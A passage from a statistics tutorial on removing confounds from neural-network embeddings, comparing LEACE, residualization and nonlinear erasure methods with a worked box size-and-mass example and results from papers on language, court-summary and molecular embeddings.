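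*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) had already found that deleting the difference between two groups' averages worked about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less. Its orthogonal projection moves each embedding perpendicular to the remaining subspace, while LEACE usually moves it at an angle.

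Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-coordinate example. The first coordinate is unrelated to the nuisance variable, and the second is the sum of the first and the nuisance variable. The orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which produces a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, which produces a mean squared change of 1.

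An unpenalized linear probe scores the same after either projection, because both delete only s. The smaller change can matter if the probe has a ridge penalty, if the analyst compares distances between embeddings, or if the edited embedding goes back into the network to test whether the network uses the variable.

LEACE removes at most one direction per nuisance column, so erasing c, c² and c³ removes at most three. Belrose and colleagues compared LEACE with INLP by erasing 18 part-of-speech categories from the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common category.

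They also erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The rate at which the profession classifier recognized people's professions differed between women and men by 0.198 on average before the erasure and by 0.084 after it. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns gender across the whole dataset, while the gap compares men and women within each profession.

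### Erasing size from an embedding of mass

When LEACE is applied to embedding B alone, every box receives the same erased embedding. B has one coordinate, 0.8c + 0.6d + noise, and its covariance with log size is 0.8. The projection P is therefore a single number that must satisfy 0.8P = 0, so P is 0. The other formula gives the same answer because, with only B available, the predicted size is a multiple of B, and residualizing B on a multiple of itself leaves nothing.

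After erasure, a probe for mass scores 0 on both A and B. A score of 0 after linear erasure therefore does not show that the embedding held only size.

If the analyst knows the size of every box, a smaller edit is possible. Belrose and colleagues call this variant Oracle LEACE, and its formula is

x′ = x − (s / var(c)) (c − c̄),

where c̄ is the average log size. This is the residual from a least-squares regression of the embedding on size, shifted to keep the original average. Residualizing the embedding, as in the previous section, is thus the smallest possible change that leaves every coordinate uncorrelated with size. For B, it leaves 0.6d + noise, as before. The mean squared change is 0.64, compared with 1.2 when LEACE deletes B.

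The table shows how well a linear probe predicts the residual mass after each kind of erasure, for a large population of boxes.

| Embedding | R² after LEACE | R² after Oracle LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| A (size plus noise) | 0 | 0 |
| B (mass plus noise) | 0 | 0.64 |
| B and A together | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| B and exact size | 0.64 | 0.64 |

LEACE can keep the information about mass only if the embedding provides a way to cancel out size. A linear probe on the erased embedding is equivalent to a probe on the original embedding whose predictions are uncorrelated with size. With A and B, every such probe is a multiple of 0.8A − B, so its predictions include the noise in A. An exact size coordinate would add no such noise. The more accurately the embedding encodes size, the closer LEACE's result is to the one obtained with measured sizes.

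When the analyst has measured every box, this makes LEACE a poor choice for testing whether an embedding encodes mass beyond size, and Oracle LEACE gives a more sensitive test. LEACE is more useful when new inputs lack measurements. With either method, the analyst should estimate s and the other averages on the training boxes only, for the same reasons as in the nuisance regression. A related method, SPLINCE, also preserves the embedding's covariance with a chosen task label.

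### Source and language in document embeddings

Text embeddings have a confound much like size. Two documents may be close together because they share a language or a publisher, even if their subjects differ. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase such variables from ten embedding models and measured whether documents about the same subject became easier to match.

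One test used summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. For each pair of languages, Fan and colleagues pooled 2,048 summaries that had a counterpart in the other language with 1,760 that did not. They fitted LEACE to the language labels and then searched for each summary's counterpart among its nearest neighbours. The table gives recall@1, the share of summaries whose nearest neighbour is their counterpart, before and after erasure for three of the models.

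| Model | German–Italian | German–French | French–Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.003 → 0.023 | 0.008 → 0.030 | 0.040 → 0.260 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.600 → 0.765 | 0.596 → 0.767 | 0.968 → 0.979 |
| E5-large | 0.175 → 0.826 | 0.300 → 0.852 | 0.831 → 0.983 |

LEACE only removes information, so E5-large must already have encoded much of what the German and Italian summaries had in common, but the difference between the languages had dominated the distances. MiniLM still failed on German–Italian pairs after erasure, presumably because it encoded little that the two languages shared.

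Erasing the source also helped match English summaries of US Supreme Court cases. For summaries from LexisNexis and Wikipedia, E5-large's recall@1 rose from 0.209 to 0.381. Across all the court and news datasets, the improvement was larger where the first principal component explained more of the embeddings' variance (correlation of 0.79). In the German and French court summaries, this component separated the two languages almost exactly.

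Fan and colleagues then checked whether erasure had damaged the embeddings. They tried two erasers, one fitted to congressional bills and newspaper articles and the other to the LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries, on standard tests of legal retrieval, news retrieval and sentence similarity. Neither of the two models they tested performed worse.

The check suggests that erasure does little harm in general use, but it is a weak test of whether erasure harms content correlated with the confound. Each eraser removes the distinction between two sources, so it takes at most one direction out of an embedding with hundreds of coordinates, and the test documents came from other collections.

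The court summaries are also an easier case than size and mass. The same decisions appear in every language, so a summary's language is almost unrelated to its content, whereas size explains 64% of the variance in mass in the box example. Grouping bills and newspaper articles by topic is a closer comparison, since the two sources may cover topics at different rates. Fan and colleagues measured cluster purity, which is high when each cluster contains documents on a single topic. Purity rose after erasure for all ten models, for instance from 0.380 to 0.549 for GIST-small.

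Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the projection can distort the remaining content if that content depends on the confound, and that unmeasured confounds stay in the embedding. Erasure also did not help with English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a few articles.

### Nonlinear erasure

LEACE leaves nonlinear information about size in place. As with residualizing, adding c² or c³ to the nuisance variables guards against those terms but not other nonlinear relationships. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

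Nonlinear erasers usually train a neural network as the probe and edit the embeddings until the probe fails. For example, *Shielded Representations* (Iskander et al., 2023) uses the probe's gradient to move each embedding towards the probe's decision boundary. Such edits can produce embeddings unlike any the original network would generate, and so damage other information.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try to limit this damage by keeping the edited embeddings close to natural ones. For each embedding, their method finds the nearest unedited embeddings and the main directions in which they vary. It then projects the probe's gradient onto these directions and takes a step of at most a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. It repeats this many times, retraining the probe every eight rounds. The full version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and another projection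 that reduces differences between the two groups' covariances.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method on three concepts in 13 language models, allowing accuracy on a second, control concept to fall by at most one percentage point. After LEACE alone, a newly trained neural network still predicted the erased concept with accuracy about 19 points higher than always guessing the most common class. Applying MANCE after LEACE reduced this gap to about 1.5 points.

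Results were worse when the control concepts were strongly correlated with the erased one. In a test on 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, Avitan and colleagues measured the damage to the five other attributes least correlated with the erased one, and separately to the five most correlated. Under the stricter of two limits on this damage, MANCE++ had an acceptable edit for 39 attributes with the least correlated controls, but only 19 with the most correlated. For the attribute "male", the most correlated controls included wearing lipstick. The absolute correlation between the two was about 0.80, the same as between size and mass in the box example. Staying close to natural embeddings may not help much in such cases, because the directions in which natural embeddings vary may change both attributes together.

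MANCE does not guarantee complete erasure. Avitan and colleagues say their scores reflect one type of probe, and that the concept could still be recoverable in another way. The method also assumes binary labels, so an analyst would have to adapt it for a continuous variable such as size.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves a guarantee under strict conditions. The method trains an encoder that turns an embedding x into a new vector z, and a decoder that reconstructs x from z and the concept's true value. Because the decoder receives the concept separately, z does not have to contain it. A training penalty discourages any statistical dependence between z and the concept. If reconstruction is perfect and z is fully independent of the concept, no probe of any kind can predict the concept from z, and no other function of x that is independent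 of the concept retains more information about x.

Training may not reach these ideal conditions, so Simai and colleagues also measured what classifiers could recover. On BERT embeddings of biographies, their method reduced the accuracy of predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance, while classifiers still predicted profession with about 74% accuracy. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy was about 56% and 61% for two versions of Obliviator, an earlier nonlinear method. On embeddings from LLaMA, another language model, profession accuracy was about 81% with the new method, but classifiers could still predict gender with about 63% accuracy.

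The proof also assumes that the concept takes discrete values and that the content to preserve is independent of it. For boxes, the analyst would have to group sizes into bins, and size would still vary within each bin. The independence assumption fails if the content to preserve is mass, since mass depends on size. Simai and colleagues note that no method can then preserve all of the content and erase all of the concept. In their simulations, small departures from independence caused correspondingly small losses.

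For example, if an embedding contains the exact log size and log mass, erasing size leaves at best 0.6d, the same residual mass that regression produces.

The theory also assumes that the original embedding determines the concept exactly, which is not true of embedding B. If size, contents and noise are all normally distributed, the only functions of B that are independent of size are constants. Complete nonlinear erasure would therefore delete B entirely, as LEACE does.

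## What survives the removal

After an analyst regresses size out of an embedding, a mass probe's score may still depend on size. The embedding may encode size nonlinearly, or the recorded sizes may be inaccurate. An unmeasured variable may also predict mass, as size did, and sometimes the regression itself adds information about size to the residuals.

### Chemical composition in molecular embeddings

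Suppose an embedding contains the square and the cube of a box's log size c, where c follows a standard normal distribution. Regressing both coordinates on c leaves the residuals c² − 1 and c³ − 3c, which are uncorrelated with c, so a linear probe for log mass has an R² of 0. A nonlinear probe can still recover c exactly, because the first residual gives its distance from the average and the second then shows whether it is above or below. The probe therefore predicts log mass with an R² of 0.64, the same as a prediction from size itself.

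Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, found this problem in networks that predict molecular properties from atomic positions. Steier wanted to measure how much the embeddings encode about geometry (how the atoms are arranged). The confound was composition (which elements a molecule contains and in what proportions). Composition alone explains 39% of the variance in the main property studied, the HOMO-LUMO gap (the energy difference between a molecule's highest occupied electron orbital and its lowest empty one).

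Steier ran 2,000 small organic molecules from the QM9 dataset through ten networks and averaged the final-layer embeddings over each molecule's atoms. Six numbers described composition: the fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine atoms, and the standardized number of atoms. Steier used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. In each fold, Steier fitted a least-squares regression to the training molecules, used it to remove composition from all the embeddings, and then predicted the gap from what was left with a ridge probe. The table gives the average R² over 30 repetitions.

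| Network | Trained to predict | Original embedding | Composition removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | gap | 0.949 | 0.533 |
| ViSNet | gap | 0.877 | 0.513 |
| MACE | gap | 0.715 | 0.439 |
| MACE, pretrained on millions of structures | energy and forces | 0.786 | 0.364 |
| ANI-2x | energy | 0.771 | 0.331 |
| PaiNN | energy | 0.656 | 0.310 |
| SchNet | energy | 0.692 | 0.262 |
| DimeNet++ | energy | 0.617 | 0.240 |
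| MACE, 97 passes through QM9 | energy | 0.289 | 0.101 |
| MACE, 30 passes through QM9 | energy | 0.342 | 0.081 |

The training target mattered more than the architecture. PaiNN's score fell from 0.533 to 0.310 when Steier trained it on energy instead of the gap, and MACE's fell from 0.439 to 0.081. Replacing the regression with LEACE changed the scores by only 0.012 on average across six networks.

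Steier then probed six of the networks for average atomic mass to test whether any information about composition remained. Composition alone determines this mass, which is a weighted sum of the element fractions. Ridge probes scored about −0.003 on every network, as expected. But gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, scored 0.95 on the pretrained MACE, 0.93 on ANI-2x, 0.89 on ViSNet, 0.85 on SchNet, 0.71 on a MACE trained on QM9 and 0.68 on DimeNet++.

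According to Steier, the regression removed only the linear part of composition, and the trees recovered the rest from its nonlinear traces. The dataset probably made this easier. The 2,000 molecules have only about 220 distinct formulas, and 1,931 of the molecules share their formula with at least one other. The trees could do well by identifying a molecule's formula and returning the average atomic mass learned for it. They might do worse on a more varied set of molecules.

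Steier recommends using only linear probes on residualized embeddings, but also reports that small neural networks trained on the same residuals to predict the gap scored much higher than the ridge probes. Steier takes the difference as evidence of geometric information that the embeddings encode nonlinearly, but the networks must also have recovered some of the composition. Composition accounts for 0.389 of the variance in the gap, so predictions uncorrelated with composition could score at most 0.611. The networks scored 0.833 on PaiNN, 0.789 on ViSNet and 0.753 on the pretrained MACE.

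The best evidence that the residuals contain structural information comes from isomers, which are molecules with the same formula but different arrangements of atoms. Steier formed 38,784 pairs of isomers and trained a linear classifier on the difference between their residual embeddings to predict which isomer had the larger gap. It was right for 94.6% of pairs with PaiNN and 66.5% with a MACE trained on QM9. Composition doesn't vary within a pair, so it can't help the classifier in any form, linear or nonlinear. With the part of the embedding that the regression had removed, accuracy was 52.5% for every network, because that part is identical for two isomers and the classifier could only give the more common answer every time.

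Isomers also have the same molecular mass, so comparing them would not work as a test for mass. The equivalent for boxes is to compare ones of the same size. If the data contain too few of these, the analyst can use a flexible model to estimate the average mass at each size and subtract it from each box's mass, so that recovering size does not help a nonlinear probe predict what remains.

### Size measured with error

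The box example has assumed that the analyst knows each box's exact size. Suppose instead that the recorded log size is

c* = c + u,

where the error u has variance 0.25 and is independent of everything else. The *reliability* of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from true differences, which here is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Psychologists conventionally accept this level for a questionnaire scale.

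The best linear estimate of the true size from the recorded size is 0.8c*. Let r = c − 0.8c* be the part of the true size that this estimate misses, which has a variance of 0.2. Regressing embedding A and log mass on the recorded size leaves

Ã = r + noise

m̃ = 0.8r + 0.6d.

Both residuals contain r, so they are correlated even though A encodes only size. Their covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and their variances are 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.36 = 0.488. The partial correlation between A and mass, which is the correlation between these residuals, is therefore

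0.16 / √(0.4 × 0.488) ≈ 0.36.

The residual R² is 0.13, when it should be 0. A and c* are both noisy measurements of size, and together they give a better estimate than either does alone. A therefore helps predict mass even when the regression already includes the recorded size.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, demonstrate the same problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise on hot days. The two had a correlation of 0.49 over 120 days. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. The false relationship was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

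More data makes this worse, because the noise averages out while the partial correlation for embedding A stays at 0.36, so the evidence for a false conclusion keeps growing. The table gives the typical t statistic for A, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Analysts usually call a result significant when t is above about 2.

| Reliability of recorded size | Partial correlation | t, 100 boxes | t, 1,000 boxes | t, 10,000 boxes |
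|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 3.8 | 12.3 | 38.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 12.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 10,000 boxes, even a reliability of 0.99 typically produces a significant result. Studies of embeddings often use samples this large, so significance alone is weak evidence that an embedding encodes mass.

Westfall and Yarkoni also report that false positives are most common at moderate reliability and become rarer when reliability is very low. In the box example, the partial correlation instead rises steadily to 0.73 as the recorded sizes become useless. Very low reliability reduces false positives only if it also affects the predictor, leaving little for the regression to detect. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* derives the partial correlation with separate reliabilities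 for the predictor and the confounder, and also concludes that the drop in false positives at very low reliability is an artefact.

One remedy is to measure size better. Averaging four independent measurements raises the reliability from 0.8 to 0.94 and lowers A's partial correlation to about 0.15. If the analyst knows the reliability, for instance from the correlation between repeated measurements, it is also possible to correct the covariance directly. Writing α for the reliability and x for the embedding, the corrected covariance is

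cov(x, m) − cov(x, c*) cov(m, c*) / (α var(c*)).

For A this is 0.8 − 0.8/(0.8 × 1.25) = 0, and for B it is 1 − 0.64/(0.8 × 1.25) = 0.36, the same as with exact sizes. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build the measurement error into the regression in a similar way.

If the reliability is unknown, the analyst can calculate how low it would have to be for the corrected covariance to reach zero. The threshold is 0.8 for A, so an ordinary amount of error would eliminate the result. For B it is 0.51, so almost half the variance in the recorded sizes would have to be error.

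With enough data, LEACE erases the true size even when the analyst fits it to inaccurate records, whereas residualizing the embedding leaves some of the true size behind. LEACE uses the size records only to compute their covariance with the embedding, and independent errors do not change that covariance on average. It loses this advantage if the errors are related to the embedding, as they could be if software estimated the sizes from the same photographs.

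### Confounds nobody measured

Suppose one supplier ships books in brown boxes, another ships pillows in white ones, and nobody records the supplier. Colour then predicts how heavy a box is for its size. If supplier accounts for 40% of the variance in residual mass, an embedding that encodes only size and colour can reach a residual R² of 0.40, no matter how accurately the analyst measured and removed size.

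A residual is also easy to mislabel. Steier calls what remains after removing composition "geometric information", but acknowledges that it includes which atoms are bonded to which, as well as their arrangement in space. To attribute a score to the three-dimensional arrangement alone, an analyst would have to measure the bonding and remove that too.

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst calculates how strong an unmeasured confound would have to be to explain the result. Let ρ be the correlation between the residual embedding and the residual mass, and let a and b be the correlations of an unmeasured variable U with each of them, after regressing size out of U as well. If the analyst could also control for U, the partial correlation would be

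(ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)),

which is zero when ab = ρ. For embedding B, ρ is √0.64, or 0.80. A confound equally related to both residuals would need a correlation of about 0.90 with each, which means explaining 80% of the variance in each. If the residual R² were 0.04 instead, ρ would be 0.20, and a confound that explained 20% of each would be enough.

Inaccurate size measurements are a special case in which the true size is the unmeasured confound. After the recorded size is regressed out, the true size still has a correlation of 0.71 with embedding A and 0.51 with mass. The product of these correlations, 0.36, accounts for A's entire partial correlation with mass.

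The analyst can use measured variables as a benchmark to judge whether a strong enough confound is plausible. Suppose that, after regressing out size, material has a correlation of 0.5 with mass and 0.4 with embedding B. The product of these correlations is 0.20, and a confound would need a product four times as large to explain B's result. This is somewhat reassuring if material is the most important other property the analyst can think of. If the embedding has many coordinates, the analyst can use the probe's held-out predictions in place of the embedding.

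The calculation gives a threshold but doesn't show whether any variable reaches it. It covers only linear relationships, and U may stand for several small confounds combined. The analyst still has to decide whether U would be a confound. For example, the average density of a box's contents could easily pass the threshold for B, but density is part of what makes a box heavy, so encoding it is different from encoding the colour of the cardboard.

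### Leakage from the regression

Residualizing can distort a probe's score. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict whether brain scans came from men or women without relying on brain size. In their scans of 217 people, brain size alone predicted gender with an F1 score of about 0.8, where chance was 0.5. The classifier sometimes performed significantly worse than chance when they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before cross-validation, but it performed above chance when they fitted the regression to the training data in each fold.

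A score below chance follows from how least squares works. Regressing size out of a coordinate of pure noise using all the boxes leaves a residual with exactly zero covariance with size over the whole dataset. If the residual happens to rise with size among the training boxes, it must fall with size among the test boxes. Because mass is correlated with size, the probe learns to associate higher values of the residual with heavier boxes, but this relationship tends to be reversed in the test boxes. If the regression uses only the training boxes, the residual has no covariance with size among them, so the probe cannot learn this accidental pattern.

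Snoek and colleagues confirmed the bias with simulated features that had no relation to the target. Accuracy fell further below chance as they added features or strengthened the correlation between confound and target. Steier found a smaller bias in the molecular embeddings. Fitting the regression to all the molecules lowered the scores for the gap by 0.04 on average, and lowered the ANI-2x score from 0.331 to 0.276. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, a study of predicting sex from brain activity, also found that fitting the regression within each fold gave estimates closer to the performance on new data.

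Discarding data to remove the correlation between a confound and the label can bias scores upwards, because it can remove difficult cases from the test. Snoek and colleagues dropped 100 of 217 people so that brain size and gender were almost uncorrelated among the rest. Predictions of gender from grey matter often improved, despite the smaller sample. In a simulation chosen to show the effect clearly, the classifier had been wrong about 75% of the samples that this procedure dropped, but only 20% of those it kept.

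Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, found another kind of leakage, which occurs even when the regression uses only the training data. Residualizing a test input means subtracting a multiple of its measured confound, so the result depends on the confound even if the original feature did not.

For example, suppose one coordinate of an embedding is always 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with size. By chance, its average in the training data is 0.50 for small boxes and 0.51 for large ones. Regressing out the size category subtracts these averages, so small boxes now have values of −0.50 or 0.50, and large boxes have −0.51 or 0.49. The averages are now equal, as intended, but the exact value reveals whether a box is small or large. A decision tree can use such tiny differences, but a linear probe cannot.

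Hamdan and colleagues tested an extreme case on ten public datasets by using the prediction target itself as the confound and regressing it out of every feature. Performance fell for a linear model, as expected. It rose for decision trees on eight of the datasets, for random forests and small neural networks on seven, and for a nonlinear support vector machine on five. On a dataset for predicting which customers would accept a bank's savings offer, the AUROC of a small decision tree rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although the features had barely changed (the median correlation between the original and residualized versions was 0.99).

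The researchers tested whether the regression had revealed information hidden by the confound or added information itself. They shuffled each feature across customers before the regression, which destroys any real relationship with the target. The tree's AUROC was 0.48 on the shuffled features, about chance, and 0.99 after the regression. Since the shuffled features held no information about the target, the regression must have added the information the tree used.

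Weaker confounds can leak too. Hamdan and colleagues predicted who had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from speech recordings of 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUROC of a random forest from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing only the depression score, which had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis, raised it to 0.91. With shuffled features, the AUROC was still 0.84. A clinician using the apparently improved model could diagnose the disorder in people who were depressed.

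Hamdan and colleagues traced the leakage to features with skewed distributions or few distinct values, and found that it grew with the number of features. Embeddings can have all of these properties. In some networks, a coordinate is exactly 0 for many inputs. After the regression, its value for those inputs is −a − gc, where a and g are the fitted constant and slope. If g is not zero, c can be computed exactly from this value.

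The same mechanism may partly explain the high scores of Steier's boosted trees. To find out how much, one could shuffle the embeddings across molecules before regressing out composition. Any score above chance would then come from the regression, not from nonlinear traces of composition in the embeddings.

The shuffling test can miss leakage. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, a feature and a target were related only through a two-valued confound, and regressing out the confound raised a decision tree's R² from 0.29 to 0.42. The score on fully shuffled features was about 0, which would normally suggest no leakage. But when they shuffled the feature only among cases with the same value of the confound, regressing out the confound again raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42. Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can definitively rule out leakage.

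A linear probe is the simplest precaution, and Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models. If the analyst needs a nonlinear probe, LEACE is safer than residualizing the embedding, because it does not use a test box's measured size and so cannot add information about that size. LEACE removes only linear information, so the analyst should also residualize the target with a flexible model.

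## When real signal is removed with the confound

Regressing size out of log mass also removes the part of log mass that is correlated with size. The amount of signal lost depends on how strongly size and mass are correlated in the data and how much their directions overlap in the embedding. If the analyst removes the wrong variable, the regression can delete the mass signal entirely or create a false one in an embedding that doesn't encode mass.

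### How much mass is left to predict

If the correlation between log size and log mass is ρ, regressing out log size leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance in log mass. For the boxes, where ρ is 0.8, this is 36%. It would be about 10% if ρ were 0.95 and 2% if ρ were 0.99.

The smaller the remainder, the more the embedding's noise matters. Embedding B is log mass plus noise with variance 0.2. After the analyst regresses size out of both B and mass, the probe scores

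R² = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + 0.2),

which is 0.64 at a correlation of 0.8, 0.33 at 0.95 and 0.09 at 0.99. The embedding is equally accurate in all three cases. A low residual R² may therefore mean only that mass hardly varies among boxes of the same size.

Errors in the recorded masses lower the score further. At a correlation of 0.99, removing the confound leaves about 2% of the variance in recorded log mass. If weighing errors account for 1% of the variance, they make up half of what is left, so even a perfect embedding would score only about 0.5.

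At a correlation of 1, no signal remains, and the test cannot find mass in any embedding. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a null result of this kind in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They studied whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently, using 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deductive reasoning, ARC-Challenge for inductive reasoning, and αNLI for abductive reasoning, which seeks the best explanation of some observations. A linear probe on the model's 32nd layer identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. The researchers then regressed the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response out of the embeddings. Accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%), and they concluded that format explains the entire separation.

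Each benchmark supplied exactly one type of reasoning, so the source and the type are the same label. Regressing out the source subtracts each benchmark's average embedding (almost exactly, because the researchers used a ridge penalty), which gives all three types the same average. By the zero-covariance theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can then do better than a constant guess. Accuracy would have fallen to chance for any model, even one that represents the three types perfectly.

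The null result therefore doesn't show that the model lacks representations of reasoning types. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and suggest removing only the number of options and the response length in future work. More convincingly, they found that a probe for the source benchmark also reached 100%. This shows that the original probe was not evidence of reasoning types, but the model may still represent them. They also tried steering the model, but on at most 15 questions, which is too few to determine whether it does.

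Before interpreting a null result, an analyst can check whether the test could have detected a signal. One way is to add an artificial coordinate to the embedding, containing log mass plus a known amount of noise, then repeat the removal and the probe. If the score is still near zero, this test cannot be used to tell whether the embedding encodes mass. In the reasoning experiment, even a coordinate that encoded the correct type would have failed this check.

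### Overlapping directions

Size and mass can be unrelated in the data and still overlap in the embedding. Suppose that they are independent, but that the network encodes them along directions that are not at right angles:

x = cv + mu + noise,

where v and u are unit vectors with a cosine of ρ. Projecting out v leaves 1 − ρ² of the squared length of u. The percentages are the same as before (36% at 0.8 and 2% at 0.99), but they now describe how much of the mass signal survives in the embedding, while mass itself keeps all of its variance.

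This overlap is easier to handle if the analyst has measured the sizes. Regressing them out subtracts cv from each embedding and leaves mu + noise, with the mass signal intact. If the noise has variance 0.2 in every direction, a probe for mass then scores 0.83 at any cosine between u and v. Projecting out v, which LEACE also does here, lowers the score to 0.64 at a cosine of 0.8 and to 0.09 at 0.99.

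Without measured sizes, the analyst might look for a different linear map that removes v but leaves u unchanged. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove that such a map exists unless the two directions lie on the same line, but that it must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²).

The vector u − ρv has length √(1 − ρ²). A map that deletes v and preserves u must turn this vector into u, which has length 1, so it stretches the vector by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.7 at a cosine of 0.8, 3.2 at 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99. The map amplifies the noise along with the signal, so a refitted probe still scores 0.64 at a cosine of 0.8. If the map may not lengthen any vector, their more general bound implies that removing v completely must move u by at least 40% of its length at a cosine of 0.8.

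Samanta and colleagues measured the damage in small networks that compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. In 30 of these networks, they gave two features exactly opposite directions, although the features occurred independently in the data. Erasing one of the features with LEACE raised the average squared error in reconstructing the other from 0.020 to 0.044. Always guessing that feature's average value would give a lower error, about 0.038.

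Correlations in the data can also produce overlapping directions. When networks learned their own directions, two independent features ended up nearly opposite in 5% of runs. This rose to 48% with the strongest reduction in how often the features occurred together, although that reduction also changed how common each feature was.

### Removing a consequence of mass

So far, the removed variable has been a legitimate confound. Slide distance is different because mass helps to determine it. Suppose that a puck gives every box the same momentum. The box's initial speed is then the momentum divided by its mass, and friction stops it after a distance of speed²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. Taking logarithms gives

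log distance = constant − 2 × log mass − log friction.

Let m and k be log mass and log friction, assumed independent, each with variance 1. Leaving out the constant, the log slide distance is L = −2m − k.

Mass and friction are unrelated across all the videos, but among boxes that slid equally far, a lighter box must have met more friction. Once the distance is known, the mass determines the friction exactly. Regressing L out of both gives

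m̃ = 0.2m − 0.4k

k̃ = 0.8k − 0.4m,

so m̃ is exactly −0.5 times k̃, and the two have a correlation of −1. An embedding that encodes only friction will now appear to encode mass.

The table compares three single-coordinate embeddings, each with added noise of variance 0.2. For each embedding, it gives the R² of a probe for mass with nothing regressed out, after regressing slide distance out of both the embedding and the mass, and after regressing friction out of both.

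| Embedding | Nothing removed | Slide distance removed | Friction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction plus noise | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Mass plus noise | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Slide distance plus noise | 0.77 | 0 | 0.95 |

Removing slide distance causes the friction embedding to score higher than the mass embedding. It also erases all information about mass from the slide-distance embedding. Removing friction causes neither problem, and it improves the slide-distance embedding's score because friction was the main reason that boxes of equal mass slid different distances.

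Selecting the data can have the same effect as the regression. If an analyst keeps only videos in which the box slides between 20 and 25 centimetres, perhaps so that it stays in the frame, mass and friction will be strongly correlated in the remaining videos. Neither a held-out test set nor a larger sample would reveal the error, because the correlation is real among those videos. Analysts should therefore avoid using a variable that mass helps to determine in either the nuisance regression or the selection rules, unless they want to know what the embedding contains apart from that variable.

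### Direct and residual effects

Even when the analyst removes the right variable, it is debatable whether the part of mass shared with size should count as mass. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, separate the possible answers. They assume that the average outcome is a sum of one contribution from the network's input and another from the nuisance variable. For the boxes, with the embedding x as the input, this is

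average log mass given x and c = constant + f(x) + h(c).

They call f(x) the direct effect of the input. The part predictable from size is the average of f(x) among boxes of size c, and subtracting it leaves the residual effect. For a probe, f(x) is the embedding's contribution to the prediction when size is also available. Calling it an "effect" doesn't mean that the embedding causes a box to be heavy.

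For embedding B, the joint regression gives f(x) = 0.64B. The part shared with size is 0.51c, which has a variance of 0.26. The residual effect is 0.64 times what is left of B after regressing out size, and it has a variance of 0.23, so slightly more than half of the variance in B's contribution is shared with size. Embedding A encodes only size and gets a weight of 0 in the joint regression, so both effects are 0.

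A probe fitted without size estimates neither the embedding's effect nor size's effect correctly. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that it learns f(x) plus the average of h(c) given x, so its estimate of the embedding's effect includes some of what size contributes. On embedding A, the probe predicts 0.67A, all of which is error.

They also show that regressing size out of the finished predictions doesn't correct the error. For A, this turns 0.67A into 0.67 times A's noise. The new predictions are uncorrelated with size, as intended, but they should be 0. Scored directly against the residual mass, they have an R² of −0.25. In the researchers' simulated images, the bias of this approach likewise grew as the nuisance variable's own contribution became stronger. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell procedure avoids the problem by residualizing the embedding before fitting the probe.

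Another common approach is to train the network so that its predictions do not depend on the nuisance variable. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that this recovers neither the direct nor the residual effect when the two differ. Under this constraint, a network that received only B would have to make the same prediction for every box, at least if all the variables are normally distributed.

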